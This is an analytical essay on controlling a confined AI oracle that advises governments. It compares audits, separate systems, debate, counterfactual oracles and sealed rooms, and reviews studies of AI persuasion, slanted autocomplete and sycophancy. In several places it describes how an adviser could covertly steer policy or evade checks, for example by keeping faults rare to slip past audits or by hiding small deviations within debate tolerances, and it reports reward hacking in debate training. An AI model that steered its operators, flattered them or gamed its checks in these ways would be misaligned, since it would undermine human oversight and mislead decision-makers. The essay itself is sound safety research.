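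Armstrong gives the example of auditing 1,000 answers. If the auditors find no faults, they can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 0.3 percent. That still allows up to about 30 faults in 10,000 answers. This may be good enough for routine calculations, but one bad recommendation about a banking system could do more harm than thousands of good ones could offset. If only one of the 10,000 answers is faulty, auditors who check 1,000 have a 10 percent chance of finding it.

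Audits are better at deterring frequent faults. The same auditors have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of 22 faults, so a system that would lose its influence if they caught it has a reason to keep its faults rare. It might then save them for the answers that matter most. The operators could also check every important answer, but those are the hardest for people to check. A clean record on questions that people can solve is also weak evidence about the system's answers to questions they can't.

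An ordinary audit would also miss steering, because the auditors would find no faults. They could catch it if they measured the right side effect. In the selection model, if they worked out the hidden effect on press ownership for 20 randomly chosen recommendations, the average would usually lie within 0.44 of zero for an unbiased adviser and be about 1.16 for a steering one. The difference would probably stand out even if the auditors tracked 200 indicators and corrected for false alarms, but estimating each effect would be hard.

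### Asking several systems

Armstrong proposes putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. This works best if the oracles have different motivations and no information about one another's. He thinks restricting the information an oracle receives is usually of little use, but makes an exception here because it keeps each oracle from getting information about the others.

A second opinion from another AI system is less useful the more errors the systems share. Suppose each of three systems is wrong on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.1 percent of questions. If half of each system's errors come from a common source, such as a mistake in the texts they all learned from, all three will be wrong on about 5 percent. Adding more systems with the same flaw will not bring that figure below 5 percent.

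Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern in panels of language models. The researchers asked the models to choose between a true and a false statement about science or technology, and instructed some of them to start from a false belief about the topic. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in seven-judge panels drawn from different models, but in panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, a change small enough to be chance.

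These results also support asking each system separately. When three copies of a model judged arguments and had to reach a consensus, copies in the minority changed their answer 54 percent of the time and copies in the majority 5 percent. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. The copies were not giving advice, but advisers that saw each other's answers might well conform in the same way.

Separated systems might still coordinate, since similar systems may reason their way to the same answer without communicating. Armstrong considered checks of this kind "probably too uncertain to rely on". Such checks suit questions with a single right answer, on which honest systems should agree. For a choice among five good press schemes, the operators would learn more by asking the other systems what is wrong with the first system's recommendation.

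### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. It is a method of scalable oversight, which means helping people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, responding to each other over several rounds. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI, then picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict as a reward in training, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

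A debate can reduce a large question to one that the judge can settle. Suppose one system claims that the vouchers cost 500 million last year across 1,024 districts, and the other disputes the total. The first must give a total for each half of the districts, and the judge checks that the two add up to 500 million. If the overall figure is false, at least one of the two totals must be false too, and the second system disputes that one. After ten such steps they disagree about a single district, and the judge looks up the figure. The judge has checked ten additions and one record instead of 1,024 records.

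*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies this saving mathematically, by counting how much of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. It concludes that very little can be enough, even for complex tasks. But the procedure works only if the opponent can find the false step. In a long argument about the economy, the opponent may be fairly sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to locate the mistake.

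Theorists call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to reduce it. The same year, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) based on debate training. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), that safety case depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward, and on further assumptions about how training goes and about obfuscated arguments.

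Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about the long texts in QuALITY. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the text. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate then had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer, and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier success probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judges had not seen.

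In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given difference in ability, but that all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. This is discouraging for the boxed-AI scenario, where the difference may be very large.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each debate, one system proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with consultancy, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, though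 one of these pairs gained only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs, both on programming, changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges tended to summarise the objections as testimony instead of checking them. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so operators might get most of the benefit by asking a second system for one good objection.

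Debate has also helped human judges, though only modestly. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements on unfamiliar topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and to choose again after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Among people who consulted a single system instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the other group about 80, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

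Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among people who had read debates, 61 percent of all final answers were right, compared with 75 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28 percent of answers met that threshold, so operators who acted only when they felt that sure would set aside most of the advice and still be wrong a quarter of the time.

AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A government that replaced its human judges with a small model to save time could lose the benefit of debate altogether.

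Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a Google model, rewarding it for convincing a weaker, unchanging judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers.

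This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A critic can point out an arithmetic error in 150 words, but that is very little space to explain how a press reform might affect elections. Kenton and colleagues also had known correct answers to check against, which policy advice lacks.

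*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, acknowledges that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions and still need human judgement. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions and could not compute the judges' accuracy. Debate can help a minister see what is at stake in choosing between many small newspapers and a few strong ones, but no experiment could show that the minister chose correctly.

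A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave room for steering. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one system reports a probability for each step of a long computation and the other may challenge any report. If a report is challenged, the judge estimates the probability independently and rejects the report only if it is off by at least 1/(4d), where d depends on how sensitive the final result is to individual steps. If d is 150, errors of up to about 0.17 percentage points pass. A debater can alter each report by less than this and still win, and the information it conveys through these changes can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

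Holland and colleagues propose a further check for deviations that persist over several rounds. The check narrows this freedom but gives the judge more work. Their analysis concerns leaking information about a hidden variable, which is far simpler than steering a country, but the same freedom exists in ordinary arguments. A system could truthfully defend the vouchers by citing readers' choice or local democracy, and the minister's next question might depend on which argument it used.

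Debate is attractive for policy advice mainly because it gives a critic a reason to mention what the adviser left out. If the critic is rewarded for defeating the voucher scheme, the scheme's effect on ownership is one of its best arguments, so the operators would hear about it even if they hadn't thought to ask. Many experiments use one model for both sides, and two copies of the same steering system might both avoid the subject. But a critic that stayed silent would lose some debates it could have won, so training would tend to discourage silence, at least where the judge could recognise a good objection.

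### Scoring only hidden answers

Debate tries to catch bad advice, but a developer could instead remove the reward for giving it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. If the draw hides it, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

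R = I_E × S(F, o).

E is the event that the answer stays hidden, and I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. F is the quantity the oracle forecasts, o is its answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast earns the best expected score.

In the earlier example, the bank fails with probability 0.30 after a calm forecast and 0.95 after an alarming one. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the oracle's answer is hidden, and the score is minus the squared error. Nobody panics over a hidden forecast, so the bank then fails with probability 0.30. An answer of 0.30 has an expected score of −0.21 when hidden, and an answer of 0.95 has −0.63. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance gives expected rewards of −0.0021 and −0.0063, so the oracle does better by answering 0.30. When the answer is shown, its reward is zero whatever happens to the bank, so it gains nothing by causing the failure.

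The answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, which may differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but the predictions people saw stayed too low.

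This design suits forecasts of things that will happen anyway, such as how many newspapers will close under present law, but it doesn't suit recommendations well. If the oracle predicts that vouchers would save 80 papers and the answer stays hidden, somebody must still introduce vouchers before the prediction can be scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medical treatments. When the oracle's answer is hidden, the operators must also not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then base its answer on a world in which people had read the second's answer.

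Feedback is scarce as well. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being hidden, a government that asks one question a week gets a scored answer about every two years, and a developer who wants 500 scored answers needs about 50,000 questions. Hiding answers more often would speed up learning, but the operators would lose more of the advice. The design also assumes that the oracle aims only for this reward. If training has given it another aim, it may pursue that aim through the 99 percent of answers that people read.

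### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answers, but it can only choose from a short list considered safe. For example, the operators might list 100 companies and ask whose shares will do best next week. The reward is (100 − rank)/99, which is 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst. The operators don't have to define success beforehand, because they can judge the result subjectively. If they ask which research project to fund, they can also fund a random one and reward the oracle for how much better its choice does.

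The oracle must be myopic, optimizing only its current reward, or it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Using two oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the designers think any message of up to five bits is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could get five bits from each oracle, but people would then read a ten-bit message that nobody had judged safe. Splitting the answer is acceptable only if the operators can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second.

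Because people read the answers, self-fulfilling predictions are possible again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. Many policy questions are like this, because a scheme named by the government's trusted adviser gets money and support that its rivals don't.

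Limiting the adviser to a short list of options restricts what one message can contain, but it does little to prevent steering. The adviser in the selection model chooses among five options, which conveys about 2.3 bits per decision, so its hundred choices together hold about as much information as 29 typed characters. Protection against deliberate steering depends on myopia, which training may not produce.

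### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system whose operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, types questions and gives each reply a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the session, and the system gets zero for whatever time was left. The system maximises only the current session's reward, which is fixed before its advice can affect anything outside, so it gains nothing from power over the outside world.

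The system also has to believe that events outside the room can't affect its reward. It might instead think that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, which someone outside could later change. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the system favour explanations of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during a session. They assume that any sufficiently accurate explanation linking its rewards to outside events needs more memory than the true one. They prove that, given this assumption and a strong enough penalty on memory, the system will very probably end up with no ambitions outside the room.

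The proof covers only what happens eventually. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run, because it considers an enormous range of possible worlds. They offer it as a theoretical model for designs that a computer could run.

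A more practical objection is that the operator has to reward each answer before leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the system has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. The design therefore suits proofs, arguments and other work that an expert can judge in one session. It can also discourage useful answers. If the best reply is that the operator should go and look at last year's ownership records, the system could lose fifty minutes of reward by saying so ten minutes into a one-hour session.

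Cohen and colleagues reply that an unambitious system leaves people free to learn from mistakes. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can return with a new one and ask for the strongest argument against it. This seems reasonable for a cancer study that fails in the laboratory, but it is less reassuring for the vouchers, whose effect on ownership would appear too late to reverse.

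### Matching the method to the advice

To use these methods on the newspaper question, operators would have to split it into parts. They could audit the cost estimates, ask a counterfactual oracle how many papers will close if the law stays the same, and have a low-bandwidth oracle pick a scheme to try in fifty towns. They could also reward a critic for finding harm in that scheme. They would still have to decide for themselves what kind of press the country should have, and accept the risk of effects that appear only once the scheme is nationwide.

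| Method | Advice it suits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions | Devices and other proposals that people can check, understand and reverse | Most advice on large reforms |
| Random audits | Many similar questions that people could solve themselves | Harder questions, and protection against rare faults |
| Several separate systems | Questions with one right answer | Protection against errors or aims that the systems share |
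| Debate | Claims with a flaw that a critic can find and a judge can check | A reliable verdict on questions of value |
| Counterfactual oracle | Forecasts of events that will happen whether or not anyone reads the answer | Most recommendations and most of the feedback |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Choices from a short list with results that people can soon compare | Explanations and new ideas |
| Sealed room | Work that an operator can judge in one session | Rewards based on later results |

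## What do present systems show about people who take advice from AI?

Researchers have tested several steps of the boxed-AI scenario separately, using current AI systems and mostly ordinary volunteers. The evidence is strongest that a single conversation or text can change what somebody thinks, and much weaker on what happens when people consult the same adviser for years.

### Can an AI change people's minds?

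*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again. For comparison, other people chatted with an AI about something non-political.

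The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how much each group changed opinion compared with the neutral chat, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

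| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters improved so little after coaching that the change could be due to chance. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to groups of humans.

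In the fourth experiment, human and AI persuaders encouraged people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The humans were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect.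 The average number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75 percent, so accuracy doesn't seem to have made the claims convincing. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up.

Operators could apply the same limit to a confined system by accepting one short memo at a time, though this would not help them recognise false claims. These results suggest the system would then be about as persuasive as a well-prepared debating champion, which is still more persuasive than most officials.

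An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes an AI persuasive by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

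One of their methods resembles the steering adviser in the selection model. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models but only about 0.6 to that of commercial ones. It also raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Choosing among acceptable replies can therefore increase an adviser's influence without making it more intelligent. Operators who reward a system for convincing them could unintentionally produce a similar effect in training.

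The study checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Fact-checkers can find false claims, so operators have some hope of catching a persuasive adviser, though the steering adviser in the selection model doesn't need to make false claims.

Experiments during real elections found smaller effects in one country and similar ones in two others. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. The American sample had 2,306 people, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Scientific American reported about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

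In the American experiment, people who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump model. The corresponding figure for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada and Poland, the differences ranged from 6.3 to 9.8 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

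Facts made the model more persuasive here too, though not in every case. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with a model arguing for him, but by only 2.5 points if the researchers had told the model to avoid facts and evidence. For his rival Mark Carney, leaving out the facts made no clear difference.

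Together, these studies are good evidence that an AI can change people's opinions through text alone. They also suggest that it does so by ordinary means, mainly by giving many reasons quickly. Explaining their results doesn't require the almost magical powers of persuasion that Tegmark gives Prometheus.

### How long does the change last?

Most of AI's persuasive effect fades within months. One month after the British conversations in the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) again surveyed people from their first three experiments, five to ten months after they had talked to a persuader. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People from the charity experiment received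 a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, so its results deserve a little less weight than the main ones.

The results of the American election study were also less conclusive about a month after the conversations. The effect on how people rated the two candidates had fallen to roughly a quarter of its original size and was not statistically different from zero. People who had talked to the pro-Harris model were still 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for her, but the effect on voting for Trump had vanished. Some participants had dropped out by then, and smaller samples make small effects harder to detect.

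This fading counts against any version of the scenario in which a few conversations permanently convert a whole population. It matters less if people act while they are still persuaded. Save the Children kept the money from the first round of donations, even though the donors were no more generous than anyone else by the second round. A minister convinced by the confined system's memo for only a month would still have time to introduce the newspaper vouchers, whose effects would last.

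The scenario also involves repeated persuasion, as when Tegmark's Omegas shift viewers' opinions through a sequence of videos. Suppose an adviser discusses the same issue with somebody every month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and 60 percent of the accumulated effect fades before the next. The effect would settle at 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 points just before the next one. This assumes that the tenth conversation would add as much as the first, but people might tire of the argument or run out of doubts to overcome. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

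*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used American experiments on controversial political issues to compare generic messages by language models with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive exchanges meant to make people think harder. Neither alternative was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. The result on tailoring fits the British finding that it adds very little. The result on interaction fits less well, since the 2025 British study found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. If the British result holds for policy advice, an adviser that only sends memos would have less influence than one that answers follow-up questions.

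Suspicion can also weaken an AI's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried, over three rounds, to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. People therefore seem to care more about whether an adviser takes sides than about whether it is a machine. Their suspicion would protect operators only if they had looked for a pattern in the advice and noticed one.

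Participants in most of these experiments had also agreed to spend several minutes in a political conversation, usually for pay. Few voters would do that for a campaign, so the effects on a real electorate are probably smaller. Operators resemble the participants more than the voters, because they choose to consult the adviser and read what it writes.

### Can it change opinions without arguing?

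A suggestion that seems to be about wording is harder to resist than an argument people recognise as one. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that the assistant's slant affected the opinions in the posts. It also affected the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

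Members of the same group then tested the idea on other subjects in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024). Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing while a slanted assistant offered to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and most of them did not realise that its suggestions were biased. The shift was about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a short summary of the version that *Science Advances* published in 2026.

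AI autocomplete may shift people's opinions even when they don't accept its suggestions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, explained in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the shift appeared even when the analysis included participants who had not accepted any. The researchers also tried two interventions, which were warnings or disclaimers that the AI might be biased or wrong. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither reduced the effect, which surprised Williams-Ceci.

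*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such assistants, offers a possible explanation. Writers without an assistant search their memory for ideas, while those with one spend more of their effort judging and developing the ideas on the screen. An official who turns the confined system's memo into a law might do the same, improving every sentence about vouchers but never thinking about the small publishers because the memo doesn't mention them.

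Writing assistants don't seem to change policy opinions merely by being present. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages to improve the conversation. Participants could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views in public, but policy positions didn't change. The assistant had the effect it was designed to have, which suggests that the assistants' slant mattered in the other experiments.

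An AI can influence people without giving reasons. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at twelve faces, decided whether the group looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7 percent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3 percent when it agreed. Working with the biased AI also made people's own judgements more biased. Participants had a reason to defer to the AI, because the researchers had told them it had been trained for the task. Operators would have an even better reason to defer to a system that had been right for years.

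These experiments support the part of the scenario in which advice shifts people's views without their noticing. However, the writing studies measured attitudes in a survey after the task, and the shift may fade over the following months, as the effects of open persuasion did. Participants in these studies also worked alone, on subjects they may not have thought about much. In a government department, several people read a draft, and some may have written down their own views before seeing it.

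### Flattery and dependence in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* examines how people use AI in ordinary life by analysing 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages.

The study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what somebody really values or does next. It rates three kinds of potential harm from none to severe. Reality distortion is rated severe if, for instance, the AI confirms a delusion or invents information. The rating for value judgements is severe if a user systematically hands moral decisions to the AI, and the rating for actions is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

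Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. The study also found signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they had taken an action that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message written by Claude and regretting it. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 5 percent of those about society and culture and less than 1 percent of those about software development.

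Sycophancy was the usual cause of reality distortion. Claude agreed emphatically with users who believed that they were the victims of a conspiracy or had a divine mission, but it rarely invented claims outright. Most of these users were looking for agreement and built on each confirmation. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The researchers also tested a model that scores answers for use in training. Its developers had trained it to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for harm.

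This is direct evidence that people sometimes reward an AI for advice that may harm them, which the approval explanation for steering depends on, but it doesn't show that those ratings made Claude more sycophantic. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

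Rates this low are also sensitive to classification errors. Claude's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but if it wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two-thirds of the reported figure for reality distortion. The reported rates could also be too low, because the first screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret following advice often don't come back to tell the AI.

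Some users had come to depend on Claude for almost everything. They consulted it over dozens or hundreds of exchanges about their health, work and children, and asked whether to shower or eat first. Some became distressed when they reached a message limit. These users resemble the government that no longer dares to switch its adviser off, but a government usually has other support, while many of them had little and were in a personal crisis.

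The low rates are evidence against the idea that most advice from present assistants disempowers the people who receive it. They offer little reassurance about the boxed-AI scenario, because the study's method would miss a steered recommendation. A polite, accurate memo about newspaper vouchers, written in reply to an official's sensible question, would probably be rated "none" on all three scales. The study examined each conversation separately, so ninety-nine more memos like it would probably be rated the same way.

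It also could not measure whether people lose skills. *Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill is not always disempowering, since people who use GPS can do without navigating by the stars. The loss is disempowering if people needed the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. The ministry's media economists had such a skill, because they could judge how a press reform was affecting ownership. To find out whether reliance on AI erodes this skill, researchers would have to test people with the AI switched off, and preferably compare them with similar people who had never used it.

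### What about people in power?

*Who's in Charge?* mentions in passing that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write their speeches. Political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues (2026). Neither example shows lawmakers asking an AI which law to pass and then passing it. But an MP who writes a speech with a slanted assistant is in almost the same situation as the participants in the writing experiments, and the assistant could change the MP's opinion as well as the speech.

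It is uncertain how far results from volunteers apply to ministers and executives, who usually know more about the subject and have colleagues to argue with. Knowledge seems to help only a little. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But even the better-informed participants were members of the public and probably not specialists.

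Trusted colleagues may be a better protection. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that their human persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and that the AI might not do better than someone the listener already knows and trusts. A new system would have to compete with a minister's long-standing advisers, but after fifteen years of good advice, the minister might trust the system most.

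The same researchers worry that if every side in a political contest uses the same few AI systems, the companies that build them could sway the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This is closer to the directed variant of the scenario, in which the AI helps people carry out their own plans, and present systems already have the capabilities it requires.

None of these studies tests the covert variant, in which the AI has its own aims. In the experiments on persuasion and slanted writing, the researchers told the model what to argue for or set up its slant. The results show how much influence a system with an aim could have in one conversation, but not whether a system would have an aim of its own, or whether anyone could keep up such influence for years as the world changed.

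The election experiments offer at least a hint of the unintended variant. The researchers told the models to be fact-based whichever candidate they supported, but in all three countries, models that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, as Nature Asia reports. Nobody had asked for that difference, and it recurred in thousands of separate conversations. A reader of any one conversation would have seen only a few doubtful claims. The researchers found the pattern by comparing the two sides.

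## What does confinement protect against, and what does it leave open?

Confinement removes much of the danger, but not the danger from text, which is the only thing that leaves the box. The experiments on persuasion and slanted writing concern this remaining danger.

### What a closed box secures

A confined system cannot spread. This matters because, as Armstrong notes in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, developers need to train an AI in a skill only once and can then run as many copies as their hardware allows. He expects groups of copies to share information and work together better than any human committee, and thinks they could fill every role people fill today. A box still allows copies inside it, but only as many as the machines there can run, and none of them can take a job outside.

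A confined system also cannot move money, send messages in someone's name or operate machinery. Armstrong worries most about manufacturing, because a system that controlled a factory could build its own tools. He calls preventing this "a definite achievement". He also prefers crude physical barriers to advanced electronic locks, since an AI might find a flaw in a lock but has no limbs to break down a wall.

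Confinement also slows the system's effect on the world. A system that acts directly, at one action a second, can take about 2.6 million actions in a month, while a confined adviser whose operators carry out one recommendation a month has only that one carried out. Vinge's fast prisoner would have the whole month to think, but its advice would have no effect until a person acted on it, and the operators could use the time to consult somebody else.

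Everything the system contributes passes through one output, so the operators can keep a complete record of it. If the state of the press looks worrying in five years, investigators can read every memo on the subject. They would find it much harder to reconstruct what a connected system had done through thousands of accounts. The operators can also switch the system off without first proving that anything is wrong, and no copy will keep running elsewhere, though the shutdown may be disruptive if people have come to depend on its advice.

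These protections help most against sudden disasters. In the newspaper case, they would probably have changed nothing. The vouchers required no copies of the system and no machinery. The ministry had ample time to think, kept the memo on file and could have stopped asking for advice at any time.

### Safer than a free system, but not safe

Armstrong argues that confined oracles are "strictly safer" than general AI systems because the box removes ways of doing harm and developers can add other precautions. He also thinks an oracle is easier to get right. Suppose libertarians, communists and several religious groups each try to build a safe AI that acts on its own. Each group has to build most of its own values into the system, and none will think the others' systems safe. If they build oracles instead, Armstrong expects them all to want a system that stays in its box and answers accurately.

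Armstrong uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a given description, to compare the difficulty of building a safe oracle and a safe autonomous system. Human values take a very long description, so by this measure the autonomous system is many orders of magnitude harder to build. He adds that readers can accept the general point without taking the measure too literally.

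A libertarian and a communist could accept the same forecast of how many newspapers will close, but they would probably want different policy recommendations. They might even disagree about which side effects an accurate memo has to mention, since no memo can list them all. Armstrong's argument is convincing for proofs and most forecasts, but the boxed-AI scenario depends on recommendations.

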